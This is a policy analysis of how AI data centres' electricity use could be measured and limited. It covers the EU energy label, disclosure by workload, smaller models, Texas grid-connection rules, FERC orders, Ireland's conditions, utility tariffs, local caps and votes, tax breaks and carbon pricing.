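The label would give operators of modern AI sites no reason to make even that small improvement. *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026), part of the European Commission's March draft, puts every PUE up to 1.15 in class A. Smith and colleagues put the average for US AI facilities at 1.145 in 2024, so a typical one would already be in class A.

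PUE can also rise when electricity use falls. Suppose a site's computing equipment uses 100 units of electricity, including the fans inside the servers, and the building's overheads use 15. The operator installs liquid cooling, which saves 6 units of fan power but adds 1 unit for pumps outside the servers:

before: (100 + 15) / 100 = 1.15

after: (94 + 16) / 94 ≈ 1.17

Total energy use falls from 115 to 110 units, which saves as much as cutting PUE from 1.15 to 1.10, but the site drops from class A to class B.

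PUE also depends on where a site measures its computing energy. The July draft moves this measurement closer to the equipment, to the individual rack. The change should usually make PUE values worse, because electricity lost on the way to the rack would count as overhead, although Linklaters expects the values to improve. A site that uses 124 units in total and measures 100 at its backup power system has a PUE of 1.24, in class B. If only 98 of those 100 units reach the racks, measuring there gives a PUE of 1.27, in class C, for the same total electricity use.

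Larger savings may be available inside the servers. By the Berkeley laboratory's formula, cutting idle power from 20% to 10% of rated power would reduce the electricity use of a server at 20% utilisation by 27%. This would not improve PUE. The Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticises the draft label for leaving out the efficiency of computing equipment, and DIGITALEUROPE also acknowledges that PUE can hide inefficient use of that equipment.

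Industry groups also object to how the label treats climate and water. CCIA's *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (2026) criticises the label for applying the same criteria to sites in Finland and southern Spain. Adjusting for climate would be fairer to operators, but the unadjusted figure is more useful to a customer who wants to know a site's actual overhead.

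CCIA's warning about water is more persuasive. In the earlier comparison of cooling systems, the evaporative site had a PUE of 1.15 and evaporated about 1.5 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. It would get an A for energy and a G for water. With dry cooling and a PUE of 1.25, it would get a B for energy and probably an A for water. Most buyers would prefer the second label, even where water is plentiful and the extra electricity comes from coal.

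### The case for figures by workload

The IEA wants more systematic disclosure so that forecasts can keep up with changes in efficiency, users and tasks. Its 2026 summary does not specify a breakdown by workload, but its argument supports one. If a company's consumption rises by half, the total alone can't show whether it gained users, introduced longer agent tasks or trained a larger model. The cause matters for forecasts because a training run ends, whereas demand from serving users may last as long as they stay. Tanner and colleagues report that governments and civil society groups have asked for separate figures for training, inference and cooling.

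DIGITALEUROPE argues that even a site's total consumption is a trade secret, because competitors could use it to work out computing capacity and learn about the customer base. It also objects to publishing total water use beside water use per kilowatt-hour. If a site reported 100 million litres and 0.2 litres per kilowatt-hour, anyone could calculate the energy used by its computing equipment:

100 million litres / 0.2 litres per kWh = 500 GWh

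The calculation is right, but the result may not need protection. OpenAI has disclosed its total power capacity, and analysts can follow construction from satellite images. A current figure for training at one site is more sensitive, because rivals could use it to work out when a company had begun a large training run. Companies could avoid most of that risk and still show how much of their electricity goes to serving if they published annual, company-wide shares several months late.

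The trade association also objects that totals mostly reflect a site's size, so they are useless for comparing efficiency. That is true, but the public has a good reason to want the total because emissions and water use depend on it.

DIGITALEUROPE's criticism of measures for accelerators is stronger. Consultants to the Commission proposed rating accelerators by "total processing performance", which is based on their theoretical arithmetic speed. DIGITALEUROPE points out that GPUs in production often achieve only 35% to 45% of their peak because memory and networks limit them. It wants standards bodies to develop a better measure by 2030. However, electricity can be reported by workload without a measure of chip performance, though this requires meters, job records and an agreed rule for cases such as the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning. Tanner and colleagues describe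 a standard in development, IEEE P7100, that would cover how to measure both training and inference.

### Labels for models and public purchasing

AI Energy Score, a voluntary project launched in 2025 by researchers at Hugging Face, Salesforce and other organisations, tests models on the same type of GPU. It gives each model one to five stars for its energy use compared with others doing the same task. The ratings help buyers choose between open models they will run on similar hardware. They are less useful for commercial chatbots, because the tests don't reproduce the conditions of an efficient service and developers of closed models have to submit their own results. The ratings don't measure the quality of the answers.

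Linklaters expects public authorities to use the EU label when they choose suppliers, but the label would compare buildings. An authority that wants recordings transcribed could instead give each bidder the same sample and ask for the accuracy and the electricity used, including by idle machines and cooling. In the speech recognition tests in *Small is Sufficient* (da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues, 2025), a small model used 81% less energy than the most accurate one. Moving the same equipment from a building with a PUE of 1.9 to one with a PUE of 1.15, almost the whole range of the label, would save 39%.

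### How much could smaller models save?

Da Silva Barros and colleagues estimate that choosing smaller models could have saved 16.25 TWh in US data centres in 2025, and 31.9 TWh worldwide. They began with the most popular types of task on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and added code generation and mathematical reasoning. For each task, they found the model with the best benchmark score. They then picked the model with the highest score per parameter from those that scored less than 5% below it. No model qualified for four of the tasks, so they accepted a larger drop for those, up to 18.2%.

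The researchers measured the energy use of some models and estimated it for the rest from their number of parameters. They estimated how much people use each model from downloads, or from website visits for closed models such as GPT-4. In the main scenario, everyone using a model larger than the efficient one switches to it, which cuts inference energy by 27.8%. Average benchmark scores rise by 4%, because many people use old models that are larger and worse.

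For the United States, they applied this saving to the Berkeley laboratory's 2024 projections and assumed that inference uses 60% of AI's electricity, the share Google measured in 2019–2021. Working backwards from the result, AI's total must have been about 97 TWh:

97 TWh × 60% × 27.8% ≈ 16.25 TWh

The worldwide estimate implies about 115 TWh of inference, more than the 70 to 101 TWh that serving probably used at AI-focused sites in 2025. Applying the same percentage to that range gives a saving of 19 to 28 TWh.

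The 27.8% figure is itself doubtful, partly because downloads don't measure use. A developer may download a model once and run it a billion times, or never run it at all. The average also weights each task by downloads instead of energy. Suppose two tasks have equal downloads, but one uses 1 unit of energy and could save 80%, while the other uses 99 units and could save 20%. The download-weighted saving is 50%, but the real saving is about 21%. The tasks exclude recommendation systems, which probably account for a large part of serving.

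Benchmark scores are a weak guide to whether a smaller model can do someone's work, especially with agents, where one mistake can ruin a long task. A service could try the small model first and use the large one only if the answer fails a check. In the study's text-generation example, the small model uses about 23% as much energy as the large one. If 10% of its answers fail and the large model redoes them, the service uses 33% as much energy as sending everything to the large model:

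23% + 10% = 33%

That works best for tasks with results that are easy to check reliably, such as code with good tests. If nobody notices the errors, saving energy this way lowers quality.

Companies already have a financial reason to use smaller models, which let them serve more customers on the same chips. Some of the estimated saving will happen without new rules, and rebound could cancel part of the saving. Labels and purchasing rules are likely to help most where the person choosing the model doesn't pay for the computing, or where a buyer picks the largest model out of habit.

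## Can grid, pricing and siting rules limit growth?

Governments have more direct ways to limit growth than efficiency rules. They can decide which data centres connect to the grid and when, what large customers pay, where developers may build and which tax breaks they get. Delays and refusals restrict growth much more than charges do, because a company with billions of dollars of chips can cope with a higher bill more easily than a year's delay.

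### The Texas queue

Large customers had asked ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, for 63 gigawatts of connections by the end of 2024 and about 226 by November 2025, according to Latitude Media. By June 2026 requests had reached about 474 gigawatts, around 90% of it for data centres, ERCOT's chief executive told state senators (Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*). That is more than five times the Texas grid's record demand of 91 gigawatts, set in July 2026.

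Developers will never build most of these projects. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a company could join the queue by filling out an information form, which attracted speculators who had no financing or permits. A developer that wants one site can also apply in several places, so a 1-gigawatt project with four applications adds 4 gigawatts to the queue.

Senate Bill 6, the state's 2025 law on sites with more than 75 megawatts of demand, is meant to screen out such requests with readiness tests. According to the legal news site Mondaq, developers must show that they control the land, pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, provide financial security and disclose similar requests elsewhere.

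ERCOT has also stopped studying projects one at a time. Its first group study, called Batch Zero, will work out how much power each project can have in each year from 2028 to 2032, and which new lines that requires. To get in, a project needs an earlier qualifying study, a computer model of how its load behaves, and security of $50,000 per megawatt. ERCOT also checks a sample of applicants for evidence such as equipment orders and land agreements. Vegas gave these preliminary results in July:

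| Status | Projects | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible for Batch Zero | 326 | 204 |
| No qualifying study | 315 | 274 |
| No model of the load | 47 | 20 |

The tests excluded about three-fifths of the capacity, but those projects can apply again to the next batch, which ERCOT expected to open for applications in summer 2027. The eligible projects still total more than twice the state's record demand. The tests are a good way to identify incomplete applications but a much less reliable guide to which projects will open.

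Texas then softened its rules. In March 2026, the Public Utility Commission proposed a non-refundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt, but it dropped the fee from the final rule in September (DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). According to Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026), every applicant now pays a flat $100,000 for the initial study, whereas a 100-megawatt site would have owed $5 million under the dropped fee. A project can also fall 24 months behind schedule, up from six in the draft, before its utility must tell ERCOT that reserved capacity is going unused. This helps developers whose transformers or turbines arrive late, but it lets a stalled project hold capacity that another could use.

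On 3 August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott halted data centre approvals until the state had audited the projects waiting to connect to the grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). Projects that withhold information on their owners, finances, water use or effects on the community could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). Officials said the audit would cover 250 to 300 projects with about 200 gigawatts of demand (ABC13 Houston, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*). Many other projects fall outside the order (KERA News, 2026, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*).

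The pause looks more like a delay than a limit. ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*), and state environmental regulators were already reviewing data-centre permits again in mid-November (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). Even if the audit rejected three-quarters of the 200 gigawatts, the remaining 50 gigawatts would be more than half of the state's record demand.

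### Interruptible connections

An interruptible, or non-firm, connection lets a site open before the grid can supply it at all times, provided the site cuts its use when the grid operator asks. Texas offers this to large customers that let the operator, ERCOT, reduce their load when local lines are full, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026).

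Texas also sets conditions for sites beside existing power stations, because a data centre that takes a station's output leaves less for other users. In July 2026, the commission ruled on a proposal to add a second large load alongside one that already had to switch off in emergencies. According to Utility Dive, the commission rejected the argument that the second load could stay on, because the grid would then still lose power it needed.

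These connections limit demand at peak times, but they let a grid accept more data centres. Duke University estimates that the US could add 76 gigawatts of load this way if sites gave up only 0.25% of their maximum annual use. Because that cut is so small, the climate benefit comes from avoiding new power stations and lines, and existing gas and coal plants may run for more hours.

### Federal action

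The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between US states, mainly wants large loads to connect faster. On 18 June 2026, it ordered six regional grid operators, which do not include ERCOT in Texas, to justify or reform their rules for large customers. It preliminarily found that the existing rules may be unjust and unreasonable, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Moves to Speed Interconnection of Data Centers and Other Large Loads*. The orders themselves changed no rules (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*), and FERC took no action outside the six operators' regions (Bracewell, 2026).

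PJM, one of the six, runs the grid in 13 states from Illinois to New Jersey and in Washington, DC. It proposed a stricter rule that would cut power to large loads that did not bring matching new generation. In October, FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The discrimination problem is hard to avoid because the plan would have treated a new data centre differently from an old one with the same effect on the grid.

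The operators filed new proposals on 16 November. PJM wants to study new loads and new power stations together in a one-year review, while other operators focus on flexible loads, customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs (Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC commissioner David LaCerte has said the agency will dictate solutions if the operators don't fix the problems (Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). Most of the proposed reforms would help real projects open sooner.

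### Ireland's conditions

From about 2021, Ireland's grid operator in effect stopped accepting new data centres in the Dublin area. Electricity use by the country's data centres kept rising because operators continued to fill sites that already had connection agreements. It rose by about 10% in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office. A freeze on new connections can therefore take years to affect electricity use.

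In December 2025, the energy regulator replaced the freeze with conditions. A new data centre must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that can match the demand it requests. It must also cover at least 80% of its annual use with additional renewable electricity generated in Ireland, after a transition of about six years.

The two conditions could work against each other. Batteries can cover a few hours, but a site that has to supply its own power through a windless week will probably install gas engines or turbines. The amount of carbon dioxide the policy adds or avoids will depend on how often those generators run. The renewable condition is stronger than an ordinary clean-power contract because the electricity has to be additional, but it is assessed over a year and so has the same weakness as all annual matching.

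### Making large users pay for the grid

A utility that builds a substation and lines for a data centre usually recovers the cost over decades. If the data centre never opens, or closes after five years, other customers may have to pay the rest. Special tariffs prevent this with long contracts, minimum payments and exit fees.

In 2025, AEP Ohio, a utility that serves the Columbus area, introduced a tariff that requires new data centres above 25 megawatts to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. A developer that reserves 100 megawatts but peaks at 40 still pays for 85. After the tariff took effect, the utility's list of proposed data centres shrank from about 30 gigawatts to 13.

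That result strongly suggests that many of the requests were speculative or inflated. It is much weaker evidence that the tariff reduced real demand, because a developer with a customer and a building would expect to use most of what it reserved. Minimum payments also give developers a reason to request smaller connections. The IEA notes that they often request more capacity than they need at first, because data centres fill up with servers gradually.

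Dominion Energy, the main utility in Virginia's data-centre region, will apply similar terms from January 2027. Customers with a demand of 25 megawatts or more will have to sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of their reserved transmission and distribution capacity and 60% of their generation capacity. According to the technology site BTW Media, the Texas utility commission has proposed that large customers start paying transmission charges once capacity is ready for them, even if their buildings are not ready.

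### Do data centres raise household bills?

More demand can push electricity prices up or down. Much of a utility's cost is fixed, so new customers can spread it over more sales. But if the new customers require expensive power stations and lines, they can add more cost than revenue:

average price = total cost / total electricity sold

Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh, which makes its average price 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A group of data centres then adds 2 TWh:

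| Extra cost of serving them | Average price | Change |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million a year | 9.2 cents | −8% |
| $200 million a year | 10 cents | None |
| $400 million a year | 11.7 cents | +17% |

In the last case, a tariff that charged the data centres the full $400 million would keep everyone else's price at 10 cents.

From 2019 to 2024, growth in electricity use seems to have lowered retail prices on average. Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025) at the Berkeley laboratory found in *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* that states where use grew fastest tended to see prices fall after inflation. A 10% rise in use was associated with a price drop of about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Costs such as replacing old equipment and protecting lines from wildfires and storms better explained where prices rose.

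This study is good evidence against the claim that data centres caused the general rise in US bills up to 2024. It can't show that they will have the same effect in future, because many grids had spare capacity in those years. Cheap electricity may also attract data centres, which would make growth and low prices appear together even if growth didn't lower prices.

PJM has much less spare capacity. It holds auctions in which power stations offer to be available in a future year, and its utilities pass the cost on to customers. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year ending May 2025 to $270 for the following year, so customers were paying the higher price in early 2026. Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's markets, calculated what the later auction would have cost without existing and expected data centres. It attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion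 total, or 63%, to them.

For a household that adds 2 kilowatts to peak demand, the annual cost would be:

before: 0.002 megawatts × $29 × 365 ≈ $21

after: 0.002 megawatts × $270 × 365 ≈ $197

If data centres account for 63% of the new amount, they cost this household about $124 a year, or $10 a month. Actual bills vary because some utilities own power stations, which earn more when the price rises.

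The monitor's calculation removes all data centres at once but leaves the power stations unchanged, so it measures a short-term effect. Retired plants and slow connections for new ones also helped create the shortage. In the long run, high prices should attract new supply. The monitor's finding and the Berkeley study are compatible because they cover different years, and a grid's spare capacity largely determines whether prices rise or fall. The IEA reaches the same view in general terms.

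*Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state's legislative audit commission, found that data centres were paying their full share of costs at the time, but that building for rapid growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical Dominion household's bill by 2040, before inflation. Tariffs can reduce that increase by assigning the cost of new lines to the customers that need them. They can't easily protect households from a higher market price for generation, because every buyer in a shared market pays it.

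### Caps, pauses and votes

A cap on new connections directly limits how much load data centres can add to the grid. In June 2025, Alberta's grid operator capped new connections for large loads at 1.2 gigawatts until 2028, although developers had asked for more than 16 gigawatts. Alberta's record demand is about 12 gigawatts, so accepting every project would have required more than doubling the system. But the cap covers only power from the grid, and the province encourages developers to bring their own generation, which in Alberta is usually gas-fired.

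Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when existing ones used about 7% of its electricity. It began accepting proposals again in 2022, through a competition that required applicants to meet efficiency standards, and in 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts to four operators. In 2024 it announced at least 300 megawatts more, and late in 2025 it opened a second competition. Capacity in Singapore grew slowly as a result. Much of the demand went to Johor, across the strait in Malaysia, which had few data centres before the pause and has since become one of Asia's largest hubs.

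Most US limits are local. In September 2026, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline shown alongside DCD's article *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Such pauses usually exempt existing sites and approved projects, so electricity use can keep rising, as it did in Dublin.

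On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction in different ways, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained of utility bills, water use and air pollution.

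These votes show how unpopular data centres have become where people expect them to be built. It is too early to measure the votes' effect on electricity use. A developer turned away by one town needs only one other to agree, and the United States has thousands. Local bans will slow national growth only if they become so common that developers run out of places with enough land, power and fibre-optic cable.

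### Tax breaks, clean-power conditions and carbon prices

Many US states exempt data centres from sales tax on servers and other equipment. Virginia's exemption saved companies $928 million in the 2023 financial year, according to *Data Centers in Virginia*. The report found that companies using the exemption made about 90% of the state's data-centre investment, and that the exemption influences where they build. Repealing it would probably move some construction to other states, though companies would have built some of the exempted sites in Virginia anyway.

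States have found it difficult to repeal tax exemptions for data centres. Governors vetoed bills to suspend or end them in Georgia in 2024 and Ohio in 2025. In 2025 Minnesota ended its exemption for the electricity that large data centres use, but extended the one for their equipment to 35 years. The electricity exemption was worth far less to an AI company than the equipment exemption, because chips cost so much more than the power they use.

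A state could keep its tax exemption for data centres but attach conditions, such as buying additional clean power or accepting interruptions to their power supply. The subsidy then pays for something the public wants. This works only while the exemption is worth more to operators than the conditions cost them. Other states can also attract those operators by offering the same exemption without conditions.

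Carbon pricing charges for emissions directly. Singapore's carbon tax rose to 45 Singapore dollars a tonne in 2026. Singapore's grid emits roughly 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, so the tax adds about 1.8 Singapore cents to a kilowatt-hour if generators pass it on in full. The European Union requires power stations to hold a permit for each tonne they emit and limits the total number of permits. If a new data centre makes a gas plant run more, the plant must buy permits that another emitter could have used. This raises the price of permits, but total emissions under the limit stay about the same unless governments issue more permits.

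A simple comparison shows how little most of these measures would cost an AI company. Newkirk and colleagues' model site has 100,000 chips and uses about 0.9 TWh a year, so a site that draws a constant gigawatt would have about 970,000 chips. Suppose each costs $30,000 and rents for $2.40 an hour, and the electricity comes from gas:

| Measure | Cost to a 1-gigawatt site |
|---|---|
| Texas study fee | $100,000, once |
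| Texas security deposit | $50 million, refundable |
| Carbon price of $50 a tonne | $176 million a year |
| Electricity price up from 8 to 16 cents | $700 million a year |
| 6% sales tax on the chips | $1.7 billion per set of chips |
| One year's delay | $20 billion in lost rent |

The deposit equals about one day's rent on the chips. The sales tax equals about a month's rent, so a developer should accept it if the state can connect the site a month sooner. A year's delay would cost about 30 times as much as doubling the price of electricity would add in a year, though the figure for delay is an upper estimate.

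Charges can still have some effect. They deter speculators, who have no chips to earn the money back, and they affect ordinary data centres more because electricity is a larger part of their costs. A carbon price can also change which power plants supply a site, even if it hardly changes how much electricity the site uses. A price of $50 a tonne makes coal power about 2.7 cents per kilowatt-hour more expensive relative to gas.

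### The case against limits

Some opponents of limits argue that a country that restricts data centres will lose the AI industry, and the influence that comes with it, to rivals. This argument is more convincing against a national limit than a local one, since a refusal in one Virginia county doesn't stop a company from building in Ohio. Companies can also develop models in one country and run them in another, which weakens the argument. The location of the machines matters most during a trade dispute or a war, when a country could lose access to computing abroad.

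Local governments have a more immediate reason to object. Data centres pay a lot of property tax and need few schools or roads. They provided about 31% of Loudoun County's revenue, according to *Data Centers in Virginia*. If growth stops, a county that depends on this money has to replace it or cut services. But a finished data centre employs few people for its size, so a place that waives most of the tax may gain little.

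The environmental objection is that a limit may only move the emissions. If part of the work moves to another grid, emissions fall only while:

share that moves < carbon intensity at home / carbon intensity elsewhere

Malaysia's main grid emits roughly 770 grams per kilowatt-hour, compared with Singapore's 400. If more than about 52% of the work that Singapore refused went to Johor, in Malaysia, total emissions rose. The threshold is much lower for a very clean grid. Refusing a data centre in France, where the grid emits 43 grams, would increase emissions if more than 8% of its work went to sites like those in Tennessee, where the grid emits 512. These are average rates, and using marginal rates could change the result in either direction.

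Readiness tests or caps that cover only grid connections can also lead impatient developers to build their own gas plants. In Texas, for example, sites with no grid connection generally fall outside ERCOT's process, according to The Energy Mag. Rules on air permits and on-site generation would have to cover the same projects to prevent a switch to on-site gas.

How much a limit reduces global electricity use depends on whether chips or power is scarcer. If chips are scarcer, those meant for a refused site will go to another one and electricity use will hardly change. If chips are waiting for powered buildings, as BloombergNEF's analysis suggests, each refusal leaves some of them switched off for longer. Limits should therefore reduce electricity use most when power is scarcer, which is also when companies have most to gain from avoiding them.

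### Training can move further than serving

These rules all treat training and serving the same way, but they probably affect them differently. Training doesn't need to be near users, so a cap in one region will tend to move it elsewhere rather than prevent it.

Serving can move too, though less freely. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a server 5,000 kilometres away adds at least 50 milliseconds to each exchange. This delay matters more for a voice assistant than for a chatbot. Some customers also have contracts or legal duties that require their data to stay in a particular country. Johor is so close to Singapore that distance made almost no difference, and a limit covering a wider region would have kept more of the serving within it.

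| Measure | Training | Live serving |
|---|---|---|
| Connection tests and delays | Large sites face them most often; can look for power elsewhere | Can use smaller sites or existing capacity |
| Interruptible connection | Can pause, at the cost of delay | Needs spare machines in another region |
| Minimum payments | Cheap if the site runs steadily | Costly if the operator reserves capacity it seldom uses |
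| Local cap or ban | Moves far away | Moves nearby if it can |
| Carbon price | Can move to a cleaner grid, or an unpriced one | Can send some requests to cleaner grids |

Tariffs that charge for peak demand could add more to the price of each kilowatt-hour for inference than for training. Suppose a utility charges $15 a month for each kilowatt of peak demand. A training site that averages 80% of its peak would pay 2.6 cents per kilowatt-hour in demand charges, while an inference site that averages 40% would pay 5.1 cents. The inference operator could lower its charge per kilowatt-hour by running training or batch work in quiet hours, which would use more electricity without raising the peak.

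Size thresholds could leave many inference sites outside these rules. *From Barrier to Bridge* gives 10 to 30 megawatts as the typical range for such sites. That is below the 75 megawatts at which the Texas law applies, and many sites would also fall below the 25-megawatt threshold for the tariffs in Ohio and Virginia. Inference could therefore keep growing through many small sites while the strictest rules apply to large training campuses. Regulators could close that gap by counting the combined load of all the sites one company connects in a region, but the rules would then also cover ordinary data centres that have little to do with machine learning.
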